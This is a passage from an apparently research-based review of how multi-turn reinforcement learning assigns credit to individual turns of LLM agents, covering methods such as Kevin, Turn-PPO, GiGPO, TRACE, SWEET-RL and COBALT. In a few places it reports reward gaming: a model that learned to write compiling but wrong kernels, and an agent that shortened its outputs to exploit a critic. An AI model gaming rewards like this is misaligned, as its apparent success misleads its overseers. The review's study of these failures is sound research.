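| Maximum, discount 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

In the experiments, summing scores with a discount of 0.4 gave weaker first drafts but the best results after eight turns. Taking the maximum with a discount of 0.8 worked better when the model had fewer turns. The table suggests one problem with summing at 0.8. Turn 3 has the best kernel but gets the least credit, because the credit for each earlier turn includes a large share of turn 3's score as well as other scores.

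One of Kevin's test attempts at writing a three-dimensional convolution shows why later scores matter. Its first kernel ran 1.06 times as fast as PyTorch, and its second failed to compile. On turn 3 it reordered the loops to read memory more efficiently, but the kernel ran at only 0.61 times PyTorch's speed. On turn 4 it got the reordering right and reached 1.19 times PyTorch's speed. The next two edits were minor and had no measurable effect. On turn 7 it made the convolution's size a fixed constant, which allowed the compiler to unroll the inner loops, and the speedup rose to 1.93.

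If training had used these seven turns, turn 3 would have received a return of 1.90 and turn 1 only 1.66, although turn 1's kernel was much faster. The discounted sum would have rewarded a slow draft that led to later improvements. But it credits a turn for whatever comes after it, whether or not the turn helped, so turn 6, which made no progress, would have received 2.38, more than the 2.23 for the breakthrough on turn 7.

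### How Kevin trained, and what it gained

Kevin started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained on 180 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at a task, with four turns per attempt. The training program treated every turn as a separate example and normalized all 64 returns together to compute the advantages. Because the model's full reasoning would have reached 50,000 to 100,000 tokens within a few turns, later turns received only the earlier kernels, their results and a short summary of the reasoning behind each one.

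When the researchers gave points for intermediate goals such as compiling, the model learned to write kernels that compiled but gave wrong results. The discounted sum avoids this problem because a failed draft earns nothing unless a correct one follows. In single-turn trials that gave correctness a weight of 1 instead of 0.3, the model concentrated on correct kernels and neglected speed, and its reward levelled off and then fell. With a weight of 0, the reward also stopped rising. In another trial, a penalty for long responses made a smaller model stop writing out its reasoning within ten steps.

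For comparison, Baronio and colleagues trained the same starting model to write each kernel in a single turn. They tested both versions on 100 new tasks, with 16 attempts per task and eight turns per attempt.

| Result on 100 tasks | Before training | Single-turn training | Kevin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one correct kernel | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| Average speedup of the best kernel | 0.53x | 0.85x | 1.10x |
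| Tasks with a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch | 23% | 43% | 43% |
| Tasks with a kernel at least 1.5 times as fast | 10% | 16% | 20% |

The two kinds of training made the model equally good at finding a correct kernel and at matching PyTorch's speed. Kevin's advantage came from larger speedups on some tasks. The results in the last row differ by only four tasks, and a few very fast kernels could explain much of the gap in the average.

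Kevin's advantage also depended on being able to revise. When each model wrote 128 independent kernels per task with no feedback, the single-turn model reached an average best speedup of 0.70x and Kevin reached 0.65x. This is consistent with Kevin having learned to improve its own drafts. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the credit rule, because Kevin also practised revising during training and wrote four times as many kernels per task at each step.

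Long training made Kevin unstable, and it began to write repetitive nonsense, first in the final turn and then in earlier ones. An early sign was a change in the opening words of its reasoning. Its base model, QwQ-32B, always begins with "Okay," but after about 40 steps Kevin began to use variants such as "Okay Amigos". Changing how the training loss handled length and strictly limiting the size of each update delayed the nonsense until step 100.

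### Which turns to compare

Kevin's training compares every turn of every attempt with a single average return, which adds noise. If every kernel in a four-turn attempt scores 1 and the discount is 0.4, the returns are 1.62, 1.56, 1.40 and 1.00, because an earlier turn's return includes more later scores. Their average is 1.40, so the last turn gets a negative advantage even though its kernel is as good as the others. The average direction of the update stays the same, but each update becomes less reliable.

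Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, compare each turn with the average for the same turn in the other attempts. GRPO also includes the attempt being scored in the average, so an unusually good result raises its own baseline. With $N$ attempts, this multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/N$, which is 0.94 for 16 attempts and 0.75 for four. If several attempts end early or run out of context, fewer reach the later turns, so those turns would count for less than earlier ones under GRPO's average.

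Dr. Kernel uses three turns and no discount. When Liu and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so that each turn received only its own score, the quality of the first drafts fell substantially. The first turn no longer had any reason to prepare for later ones. (MONA, a safety method that a later section covers, limits credit to the current step on purpose.)

Discounting is much less informative when only the outcome has a score. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a model to solve maths problems using code in up to three turns. A correct final answer earns 1, and any turn with a formatting error loses 0.1. With a discount of 0.9, the turns of a correct three-turn attempt without errors get 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so a useless middle turn gets as much credit as an essential one.

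Ding and colleagues give failed attempts up to half a point for code that resembles the code in successful attempts. This helps to rank the failures, but it doesn't judge each turn separately. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a method that checks progress at the end of each segment of a long attempt and combines this with the final outcome. Such methods all depend on a program that can recognize partial success.

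### A critic that values whole turns

Where no such program exists, a critic can predict how likely the attempt is to succeed from each point. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early alternative to PPO's token-by-token critic. In one of its experiments, an older method that treated tokens as actions took more than ten days to converge, while imitating successful attempts took less than a day.

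ArCHer treats the model's complete output as one action and learns two functions. $V(h)$ estimates the future reward from history $h$, and $Q(h,a)$ estimates it after the model has also chosen output $a$. Training moves them towards these targets:

$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(h'), \qquad V(h) \leftarrow \text{average of } Q(h,a) \text{ over the policy's outputs}$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the environment replies. The final score first changes the estimate for the last turn, then for the turn before it, and so on. In a long software task, the score's effect therefore passes back through dozens of turns instead of many thousands of tokens. The difference $Q(h,a) - V(h)$ is the turn's advantage, and ArCHer gives it to every token in the turn. The critic can also learn from stored attempts by older versions of the policy, which helps when interaction is slow or expensive.

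Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, adapt PPO in a similar way. They argue that a token-level critic has to handle two very different kinds of change. While the model writes, each new state adds one token, but between turns a whole page of tool output may arrive at once. Their critic makes one prediction per turn, just before the model starts to write. The advantage comes from a standard formula called generalized advantage estimation:

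$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

The first part, $\delta_t$, is any reward on the turn plus the change in the critic's prediction. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit each turn gets for later changes. Here is an example using the six-turn date-bug attempt, with invented predictions, no discount and a final score of 1.

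| Turn | Action | Predicted chance of success before the turn | Advantage if λ = 0 | Advantage if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 2 | Runs the failing test | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| 3 | Opens `dates.py` | 0.60 | −0.05 | +0.40 |
| 4 | Makes the wrong edit | 0.55 | −0.15 | +0.45 |
| 5 | Gets the full error and opens `reader.py` | 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| 6 | Restores `dates.py` and fixes `reader.py` | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

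At $\lambda = 0$, the wrong edit correctly gets a negative advantage, but only because the critic's predictions are good. At $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel out and each turn gets the final score minus the prediction before that turn, so the wrong edit gets +0.45. At 0.95, a common setting, it would still get +0.41. Raising $\lambda$ makes the advantage depend less on the critic's accuracy and more on how the rest of the attempt happened to go. A turn-level critic can therefore reinforce a mistake in a successful attempt and correct it only by averaging over many attempts.

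Turn-PPO gives every token in a turn the same advantage. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, add finer distinctions within the turn. Their critic has two outputs, one that values whole turns and one that values individual tokens. The advantage of token $j$ in turn $k$ is

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{token}}_k}\right)$$

where the bar denotes the average over that turn's tokens. Suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.4 and three tokens with token-level advantages of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The average is 0.2, so with $\alpha = 1$ the tokens get 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Their mean is still 0.4. The turn-level estimate decides how much credit the whole output receives, and the token-level estimates only divide it up. The best strength for this adjustment may vary by task, since Chen and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 3.

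To reduce the critic's computing time, VETTA keeps only the first two of the 28 layers in the pretrained text model. This cut computing time by 87% in tests on household tasks and by 91% in simulated shopping. Policies trained with the small critic also succeeded more often than those trained with the full one, so a large critic may be unnecessary in such settings. A two-layer critic could have more difficulty judging software projects, which have much longer histories.

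### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Critics can be wrong, so another approach is to try different actions from the same point and compare the results. For the date bug, one could save the container after turn 3, try several commands from there and let the policy finish each attempt. Zhang proves that such a comparison gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect, provided that every attempt starts from an identical state and everything after the action follows the same rules. Loading the same text into the model isn't enough if a file or a running process has changed.

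MT-GRPO samples several actions at every turn except the last and continues from each one, so the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. With eight actions sampled at each of the first five turns, a six-turn task needs 8⁵ = 32,768 attempts. The method also requires every attempt to have the same number of turns. Wei and colleagues therefore tested it with two turns, where it needs no more attempts than GRPO.

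Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, or GiGPO, looks for repeated states in attempts that the policy has already made. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, observe that agents often return to the same web page or room. Their program collects all the actions taken from each repeated state $s$ and compares the discounted returns that followed:

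$$A^{S}(a_t) = \frac{G_t - \text{mean of } G \text{ over all actions from } s}{F}, \qquad A(a_t) = A^{E} + \omega A^{S}(a_t)$$

$A^{E}$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the comparison between actions. $F$ is either the standard deviation or 1.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in WebShop. In one attempt, the agent clicks the second product, finds that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first product and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. If the discount is 0.9 and the purchase earns a reward of 1, the correct click, one step before the purchase, has a return of 0.9. The wrong click, two steps earlier, has a return of 0.73, and "next page" has a return of 0. The three returns average 0.54, so with $F = 1$ the advantages are +0.36 for the correct click, +0.19 for the wrong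 click and −0.54 for "next page".

The order is right, but the wrong click still has a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. Recoverable mistakes are penalized only for the delay they cause. More attempts would help if they included better choices from the same page.

GiGPO adds almost no computing time. In a test on household tasks, finding repeated states and calculating the comparisons added about half a second to a training step of about six minutes. More than 65% of the states appeared more than once. Early in training, many of the repeats came from loops and invalid actions, which became less common as the agent improved.

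In software work, useful matches are harder to define. Two agents may both be working on an unchanged copy of the date project, but only one has read the full error message. If that agent opens `reader.py` and succeeds, a comparison of files alone could credit the choice of file with a success that came partly from reading the error earlier. Zhang points out more generally that matching states in recorded attempts is not enough to identify an action's effect when something else influences both the choice and the outcome. Requiring identical histories instead makes matches rare after the first few turns. With no matches, $A^{S}$ is zero and GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

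### Measuring progress towards a known answer

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress without training a critic or repeating states. It trains search agents on questions with known answers. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. A search that uncovers relevant evidence should raise that probability.

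Let $\ell_k$ be the average logarithm of the probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls. It is zero if the answer is certain and negative otherwise, so the remaining gap is $d_k = -\ell_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. TRACE defines the value of a state and the credit for the next tool call as

$$V_k = \log\frac{d_0}{d_k}, \qquad \delta_k = V_{k+1} - V_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

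The ratio measures how much of the remaining gap a turn closes. A change from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the gap and earns 0.69, while an equally large absolute change from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02.

The credits for all the turns add up to the total change, because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \cdots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) = V_T - V_0$$

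If the gap goes from 4 to 4, then to 2, then to 1, the three turns earn 0, 0.69 and 0.69, for a total of log(4/1), or about 1.39. An extra search that finds nothing new adds 0. A detour that raises the gap from 2 to 3 and then brings it back loses 0.41 and then regains it. The agent therefore can't increase its total by adding pointless steps. The advantages in the $\lambda = 0$ column of the date-bug table have the same property. They add up to the final score minus the initial prediction, which is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

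One-step differences can miss delayed effects. A search may only return a list of links, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens one of them. TRACE can therefore credit each turn with a weighted average of its own change and the next few changes. This gives the search some of the credit, but the turn credits no longer add up exactly to the total change. The final training signal combines them with the outcome:

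$$A = \alpha_{\text{out}} A^{\text{out}} + \alpha_{\text{turn}} r^{\text{turn}}$$

$A^{\text{out}}$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, and $r^{\text{turn}}$ is the averaged turn credit, plus a share of the outcome for turns near the end.

This approach suits questions with one short, known answer. A software bug may have many correct fixes, and the probability of one developer's exact patch could fall as the agent makes progress towards a different fix. Even for a search question, the approach measures how predictable the answer is to a frozen model, which only approximates the current policy's chance of success.

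### A judge or critic with extra information

A language model can also judge each turn. Wei and colleagues use such a judge to give per-turn rewards to some of their search agents. This works on tasks where no program can measure partial success, but the judge may reward turns that merely look good.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic information that the agent lacks. In its programming task, the agent must write a Python function of up to 50 lines for a simulated colleague, whose initial description leaves out important details. The agent can ask questions over at most ten rounds, and ten hidden tests then check the function. During training, the critic receives the reference solution, which the agent never sees. If that solution treats empty inputs specially, the critic has the information to recognize a question about empty inputs as useful.

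The critic learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one with a better final score than the other. If $A(h_t, a_t, c)$ is its estimate for a turn, with $c$ as the reference solution, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_t A(h_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta\sum_t A(h_t^-, a_t^-, c)\right)$$

The plus signs mark the better attempt and the minus signs the worse one. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the totals into a probability that the first attempt is better, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The labels show only which attempt in each pair is better, not which turns were good, so the critic has to learn from many pairs which kinds of turn tend to appear in better attempts.

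The critic is a language model. It scores a turn by how much more probable the turn's tokens are under the trained critic than under its original version, averaged over the length of the turn. To train the agent, the program samples 16 possible outputs at each turn, and the critic ranks them. The program then picks one output from the top half and one from the bottom half, and trains the agent to prefer the higher-ranked one using Direct Preference Optimization, a method that learns from pairs without further interaction.

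Zhou and colleagues changed parts of the critic to see which mattered. The complete method solved 40.4% of the programming tasks. The success rate fell to 31.2% without the reference solution and to 36.2% with a conventional numerical output in place of token probabilities. Without the division by length, it fell to 3.6% because the agent began to write shorter and shorter responses.

Even with the reference solution, an untrained language model used as the judge chose actions less well than the trained critic. The length and format of a response easily skewed its judgments.

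The extra information is available in many coding tasks, because the developer's fix exists even when the agent can't see it. A critic could still penalize a sound approach for differing from that fix. Zhang regards credits from critics and judges as predictions that need checking against real outcomes. Researchers could check a coding agent's credits by restoring the project to its state at selected turns, trying alternative actions and measuring how often the attempts succeed.

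## Do turn-by-turn signals train better agents than one final score?

Turn-by-turn signals sometimes train better agents than a final score alone, but the improvement is usually modest, and a badly designed signal can make the agent worse than if it had been trained on the final score alone. In theory, the benefit should depend on how many of an agent's turns affect the outcome and how accurately the training program can identify those turns.

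### Routine turns and decision density

Much of a coding agent's work is routine. When it investigates a failing test, for example, its chance of fixing the bug is about the same whether it runs the whole test suite, runs that one test or opens a saved log. Choosing which file to change matters more, because a wrong choice may make the attempt fail. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) argue that how much training loses by relying on one final score depends more on the share of turns that matter than on the length of the attempt.

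They call a turn routine if the final score has the same probability distribution for every action the policy has some chance of choosing. All other turns are critical. Decision density, written $\rho$, is the average number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns. An agent that averages 5 critical turns out of 50 has a decision density of 0.1. The density depends on the policy as well as the task, since choosing a file stops being critical once the policy always chooses the right one.

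Under GRPO, a routine turn receives the same advantage as the rest of its attempt. If the agent opened the log in a successful attempt, training makes opening the log more likely. If it did so in a failed attempt, training makes it less likely. These changes cancel out on average. Let $c$ be the average advantage that follows a routine turn, which is the same for every action. The turn's expected contribution to the update is then

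$$c\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = 0$$

The sum on the right is the total probability of all the actions. It always equals 1, so changing the weights can't alter it.

A real training step uses a limited number of attempts, so the cancellation is incomplete and the remainder is noise. A perfect critic would avoid this noise by giving the turn an advantage of zero in every attempt, because the routine action changed nothing.

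### Why the benefit grows as density falls

Pernot and Retault measure the quality of an update by its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation from one sample to the next. Suppose a task always has four critical turns, and adding routine ones lengthens it from 16 turns to 64. The density falls from 1/4 to 1/16. The average update stays the same because the routine turns contribute nothing to it. With one score per attempt, however, each routine turn adds a similar amount of variance, so in a long task the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. Four times the variance means twice the standard deviation. With a perfect critic, the noise doesn't grow at all. This gives the scaling law

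$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{trajectory}}} \propto \rho^{-1/2}$$

Cutting the density of critical turns to a quarter therefore doubles the benefit of turn-level credit. Averaging over more attempts also reduces noise, but only with the square root of their number, so trajectory-level training would need four times as many attempts to match each doubling. There is little reason to train a critic for a long task in which nearly every turn is critical.

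The law assumes that the policy still varies its actions on routine turns. If the policy always opens the log, that turn adds no noise, and entropy collapse makes such fixed behavior more common late in training. The law also assumes that attempts in a group usually get different scores and that routine turns have no effect on the outcome. Where these assumptions fail, the benefit is smaller, so Pernot and Retault treat the law as an upper limit.

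The most demanding assumption is that the critic is perfect. If the critic's errors add variance $\sigma^2$ per turn to the update, the ratio becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}$. The table shows some values.

| Decision density | Perfect critic | σ² = 0.04 | σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.04 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

With the noisiest critic, reducing the density from 0.04 to 0.01 makes almost no difference. Even this version assumes that the critic's errors average out to zero. A biased critic that consistently overrates some kind of action would push the policy in the wrong direction.

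To test the law, Pernot and Retault built a game in which the agent chooses among four doors four times. Each choice comes with up to 50 routine turns where every path is equally good, so the longest version has 204 turns. The final score is the share of correct doors. At the start of training, updates from an exact critic had 2.3 times the signal-to-noise ratio of trajectory-level updates when every turn was critical, and 17.4 times when only one turn in 51 was. The best-fitting exponent was −0.508, close to the law's prediction of −0.5.

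The effect on training was much smaller. With no routine turns, both methods needed about 77 training steps to reach an average score of 0.9. At the lowest density, the turn-level method needed about 102 steps and the trajectory-level method about 225. The critic in this experiment approximated the value of each state by playing the game eight more times from that point, which adds about 1,600 partial attempts for a single 204-turn attempt. The step counts don't include these extra attempts.

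The policy in the game was a network with only 30,000 parameters. Pernot and Retault ran no experiments on language-model agents, and decision density in real agent tasks remains unmeasured.

### Critics compared with group averages

Wang and Ammanabrolu compared the training algorithms PPO, GRPO and RLOO on TextWorld, a text adventure game, with a reward only at the end. Like GRPO, RLOO gives a whole attempt one advantage, but it compares the attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in its group. They used a small game with two rooms and a four-step solution, and a larger one with four rooms and an eight-step solution.

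| Model and game | Before training | GRPO | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, small game | 15% | 18% | 51% | 88% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, larger game | 1% | 2% | 0% | 59% |
| 7 billion parameters, small game | 65% | 79% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion parameters, larger game | 28% | 36% | 47% | 72% |

PPO did best in every row, though RLOO nearly matched it when the larger model played the small game. Finer credit may explain part of PPO's lead, but it can't explain the 33-point gap between GRPO and RLOO in the first row, because both use one advantage per attempt. Other details of the algorithms must also matter a lot.

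Comparing Turn-PPO with ordinary PPO provides a closer test because both have a critic, but Turn-PPO's makes one value prediction per turn. Li and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on WebShop, the simulated shopping task. The average reward was 0.72 with GRPO, 0.73 with ordinary PPO and 0.75 with Turn-PPO. The gains were larger in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Replacing ordinary PPO with Turn-PPO raised the reward from 1.93 to 2.29 for the three-billion-parameter model and from 2.90 to 3.74 for a seven-billion-parameter one. GRPO's training collapsed in both Sokoban runs.

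Li and colleagues investigated these collapses in a separate WebShop experiment with a different model. They tried removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, removing its penalty for drifting from the starting model, and using a wider variety of tasks in each batch. None prevented the collapse. They attribute it to the uniform advantage and the noise in group averages.

However, besides changing how credit is assigned, Turn-PPO applies PPO's limit on policy change to whole turns instead of single tokens. This blocks updates far more often, which Li and colleagues think makes training steadier. In the WebShop comparison with GRPO, task variety also differed. Each batch of 256 attempts covered 256 different shopping requests under PPO but only 16 under GRPO.

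### How much TRACE adds to the final score

Tao and colleagues kept the starting model, training questions, search tools and final reward the same for every method. TRACE adds credit for search steps that make the known answer more probable. These are the results on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
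|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 36.4% |
| GSPO | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| GiGPO | 27.7% | 33.0% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 42.6% |

TRACE beat GRPO, which trains on final scores alone, by 5.6 points with the smaller model and 6.2 with the larger one. The larger model also learned faster with TRACE, scoring higher after 160 training steps than it did after 200 with GRPO. Most of the improvement still came from the final score, since GRPO alone achieved about four-fifths of TRACE's total gain at both sizes.

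Like GRPO, GSPO uses only the final score, but it measures how far the policy has changed over a whole sequence instead of token by token. With the larger model, this difference alone produced more than half of TRACE's gain over GRPO. GiGPO, which assigns turn-level credit by comparing actions from repeated states, did worse than GRPO at both sizes. Turn-level credit therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, even on tasks where another way of calculating it works well.

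TRACE was sensitive to its settings. With the smaller model, the score was 30.0% without turn credit and 35.6% when each turn shared credit with the next few. Sharing it across too many later turns reduced the score to 28.9%, below plain GRPO. Increasing the turn signal's weight raised the score from 33.6% to 35.6%, but increasing it further lowered the score to 31.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance, but a poor choice of settings could erase the whole gain.

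### When denser rewards fail to help

Wang and Ammanabrolu also varied how often a text game rewarded the agent for progress. The seven-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 29% before training.

| Average number of steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (only at the end) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

The densest rewards worked better than a single final reward under both algorithms. The middle setting helped RLOO but left PPO at its starting success rate. The test used 100 games, which gives each success rate a standard error of about five percentage points. PPO's fall from 41% to 29% could therefore be chance, even before allowing for differences between training runs. Chance in the test games alone is unlikely to explain its rise from 29% to 58%. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that developers need to tune the density of rewards to the algorithm,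 and warn that poorly designed intermediate rewards can mislead the agent.

In one tool-use experiment, scoring each turn produced a weaker agent on multi-turn tasks than using one final score. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, used a language model as the simulated user, tools and judge when training agents. Their standard method uses one final score. For comparison, they replaced it with scores for each turn, given by the model simulating the user or tool. On the multi-turn part of a tool-use benchmark, a four-billion-parameter agent scored 32.12 before training, 35.62 after training with the final score, and 33.00 after training with turn scores, which lost most of the gain. On two single-turn parts, results from the two methods differed by less than a point, in opposite directions.

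Tang and colleagues describe their rule for turn scores as naive. It turns a score $r_t$ into an advantage of $(r_t+1)/2$ if the score is zero or above, and $(r_t-1)/2$ if it is negative. A neutral score of 0 therefore gets an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces a turn that did nothing noteworthy. The rule doesn't compare a turn with what the policy would normally achieve, and it gives an early turn no credit for making later ones easier. The experiment therefore tests only one weak design. The drop from 35.62 to 33.00 is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the higher score, 32.38 to 39.00, includes the lower one, and each method had only one training run.

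### A large coding gain that is hard to interpret

Wang and Ammanabrolu report the most striking comparison for coding. They used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems. The model scored 4% before training. It scored 4.2% when trained with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that fine-grained rewards are essential for complex tasks.

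Their evaluation set had only 25 tasks. With one attempt per task, the share of tasks solved would have to be a multiple of 4%, but the reported figures are 4.2% and 22%. The paper calls these figures success rates, but it also says that it reports "test suite passing ratios" for SWE-Gym. If that means the average share of tests passed, the graded reward trained the agent directly on the evaluation metric, and an agent could score 22% by passing some tests on every task without fully fixing any bug. If the figures instead measure complete fixes, the difference is four or five tasks.

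The graded reward also appears to be a single score given at the end of the attempt. Wang and Ammanabrolu call it dense because it can take many values, but it doesn't identify which turns helped. The result is therefore evidence about how detailed the final score should be, and it doesn't settle whether scoring each turn trains better agents.

Partial scores may help so much here because GRPO provides a training signal only when attempts at the same task receive different scores. The policy made four attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 4% chance of passing every test, all four fail 85% of the time, and a pass/fail reward then gives them all the same score. Partial scores can rank those failures. A pass/fail reward can still work when the starting model is stronger, as it did for Nebius's agent after its warm-up.

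The source of the partial scores mattered too. When language models wrote the tests for the reward, the results were 7.2% with a specialized eight-billion-parameter model and 9.3% with GPT-4.1. These figures use the same unclear metric, but they suggest that partial scores help less when the tests behind them are less reliable.

### The case for rewarding one turn at a time

In some coding tasks, dividing up credit for later results may be unnecessary. Jain and colleagues argued this in 2025 with a method called muCode, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) build on the argument in *Bridging Online and Offline RL* with a method called COBALT. Both methods are for contest-style programming, where the model writes a complete program, sees a failed test and then writes another complete program. A bad program stays in the history as text, but it does not damage any files that the next one depends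 on, so the best policy could write a correct program on the next turn however bad the last one was.

The formal name for this property is one-step recoverability. Let $R(s,a)$, between 0 and 1, be the share of hidden tests that program $a$ passes, and let $A^*$ be the advantage under the best possible policy. If the choice of program doesn't affect what that policy can achieve later, the future rewards cancel and

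$$A^*(s,a) = R(s,a) - \max_{a'} R(s,a'), \qquad -1 \le A^*(s,a) \le 0$$

A program that passes 20% of the tests when a perfect one is possible has an advantage of −0.8. The loss from a bad program can never exceed one turn's reward, so training can treat each turn as a separate problem and reward each program for its own test results.

COBALT first collects attempts of up to three turns from a reference model and cuts them into partial histories. During training, the policy continues each history with a single program, and GRPO compares several such programs. The reward combines the share of tests passed, any improvement on earlier programs and correct formatting. This takes less compute than generating a new multi-turn attempt for every update.

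On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with COBALT solved 34.9% after three revisions. Multi-turn GRPO reached 30.5%, and VeRPO, a variant with denser rewards, reached 33.1%. On the first program, COBALT scored 26.8%, slightly below multi-turn GRPO's 28.4% and VeRPO's 29.1%, so its lead came from revising. The figures for the other two methods come from an earlier paper, and differences in training data or set-up could account for some of the gap. Still, COBALT shows that a model can learn to revise programs well without receiving credit for later turns.

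The argument depends on what the best possible policy could do, but a real model may be unable to write a correct program from every history. Chen and colleagues recognize this gap and keep only attempts in which the reference model wrote at least one correct program. The gap can matter for GPU kernels, where each turn also produces a complete program, but a slow kernel can contain the idea that a limited model needs to write a fast one. Dr. Kernel's first drafts got much worse when each turn was credited only with its own score.

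Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward one-turn training can lose, without assuming one-step recoverability. If $\eta$ limits how far the policy may move from the reference model and $T$ is the number of turns, the loss in average reward per turn is at most of order $T\sqrt{\eta}$. This bound can be useful for three turns, but for 100 turns it is about 33 times as large and may exceed 1, the largest possible loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

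### Why repository work is different

An agent repairing a software project may make changes that persist, such as overwriting a file, installing a different version of a library or altering a database. Some of these changes are easy to undo. In the date-bug example, turn 6 both restored `dates.py` and corrected `reader.py`. An agent that already knew the solution could often restore the files and apply the fix from almost any state with one long command. But it could not recover deleted data that had no copy, or take back a message it had sent.

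A more common difficulty is that the agent doesn't know the solution and has to look for it. Listing files and reading an error message don't change any test results, so a reward for immediate test results would give both turns nothing. The date-bug agent found the fault at turn 5 by rerunning the test with the full error, but all the visible reward came at turn 6. If earlier turns got no credit for later rewards, training would not encourage this investigation.

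Wang and Ammanabrolu's coding agent did better with more tool calls, which fits this account, since a model that could write a correct fix from any state would have had little need for the extra calls. However, that experiment also changed the text limit, and its metric is as unclear as the one in the reward comparison.

Lasting mistakes may also explain why Turn-PPO helped more in Sokoban than in WebShop. A shopper can return to an earlier page, but a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Two environments are too few to establish the pattern, and these two differ in many other ways. For repository work, the one-step argument suggests that writing a self-contained function with good tests may need only immediate rewards, while training has to account for later consequences when the agent chooses what to inspect or makes a change that is hard to undo.

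### When text cannot reveal a turn's credit

Even a complete transcript may not show whether an action helped. Zhang proves that when part of the state is hidden, the text, actions and outcomes can be consistent with opposite answers. Suppose a log contains many attempts with the same text up to a certain point. In half of them, the agent rebuilt the project before testing it, and in the other half it tested immediately. Every attempt succeeded, but the agent's choice matched a condition that the log doesn't record, perhaps because an older harness displayed a warning without saving it.

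| Hidden condition | What the agent did | The other choice in world A | The other choice in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Rebuilt, and succeeded | Testing at once would have failed | Testing at once would have succeeded |
| No warning | Tested at once, and succeeded | Rebuilding would have succeeded | Rebuilding would have failed |

In world A, rebuilding always works and testing at once works half the time, so rebuilding raises the average chance of success by 0.5. In world B, rebuilding works half the time and testing at once always works, so rebuilding lowers it by 0.5. Both worlds produce the same log, so no critic, judge or formula based only on the log can determine whether rebuilding deserves positive or negative credit, even with many more attempts of the same kind.

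The basic policy gradient avoids this problem when it learns from the current policy's own attempts. The policy samples its actions based only on the text it sees, so a hidden condition can't influence its choices, and the gradient estimates are correct on average over many attempts. The risk is greater when a method learns from another agent's logs, matches states that only look alike, or asks a judge to explain one finished attempt.

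One way to settle the question is to try both actions from the same restored state, as the previous section described. Attempts from the same state can still differ by chance, so Zhang recommends repeating the same branch several times to measure that variation before attributing a difference in scores to the action.

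## What does a trained agent do better than the model it started from?

Multi-turn training mainly makes an agent better at recovering from mistakes and completing long tasks. The trained agent's individual actions are not reliably better, and it can do worse than the original model when it has few turns. The most detailed evidence comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which compared Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters before and after training.

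### Counting attempts and turns

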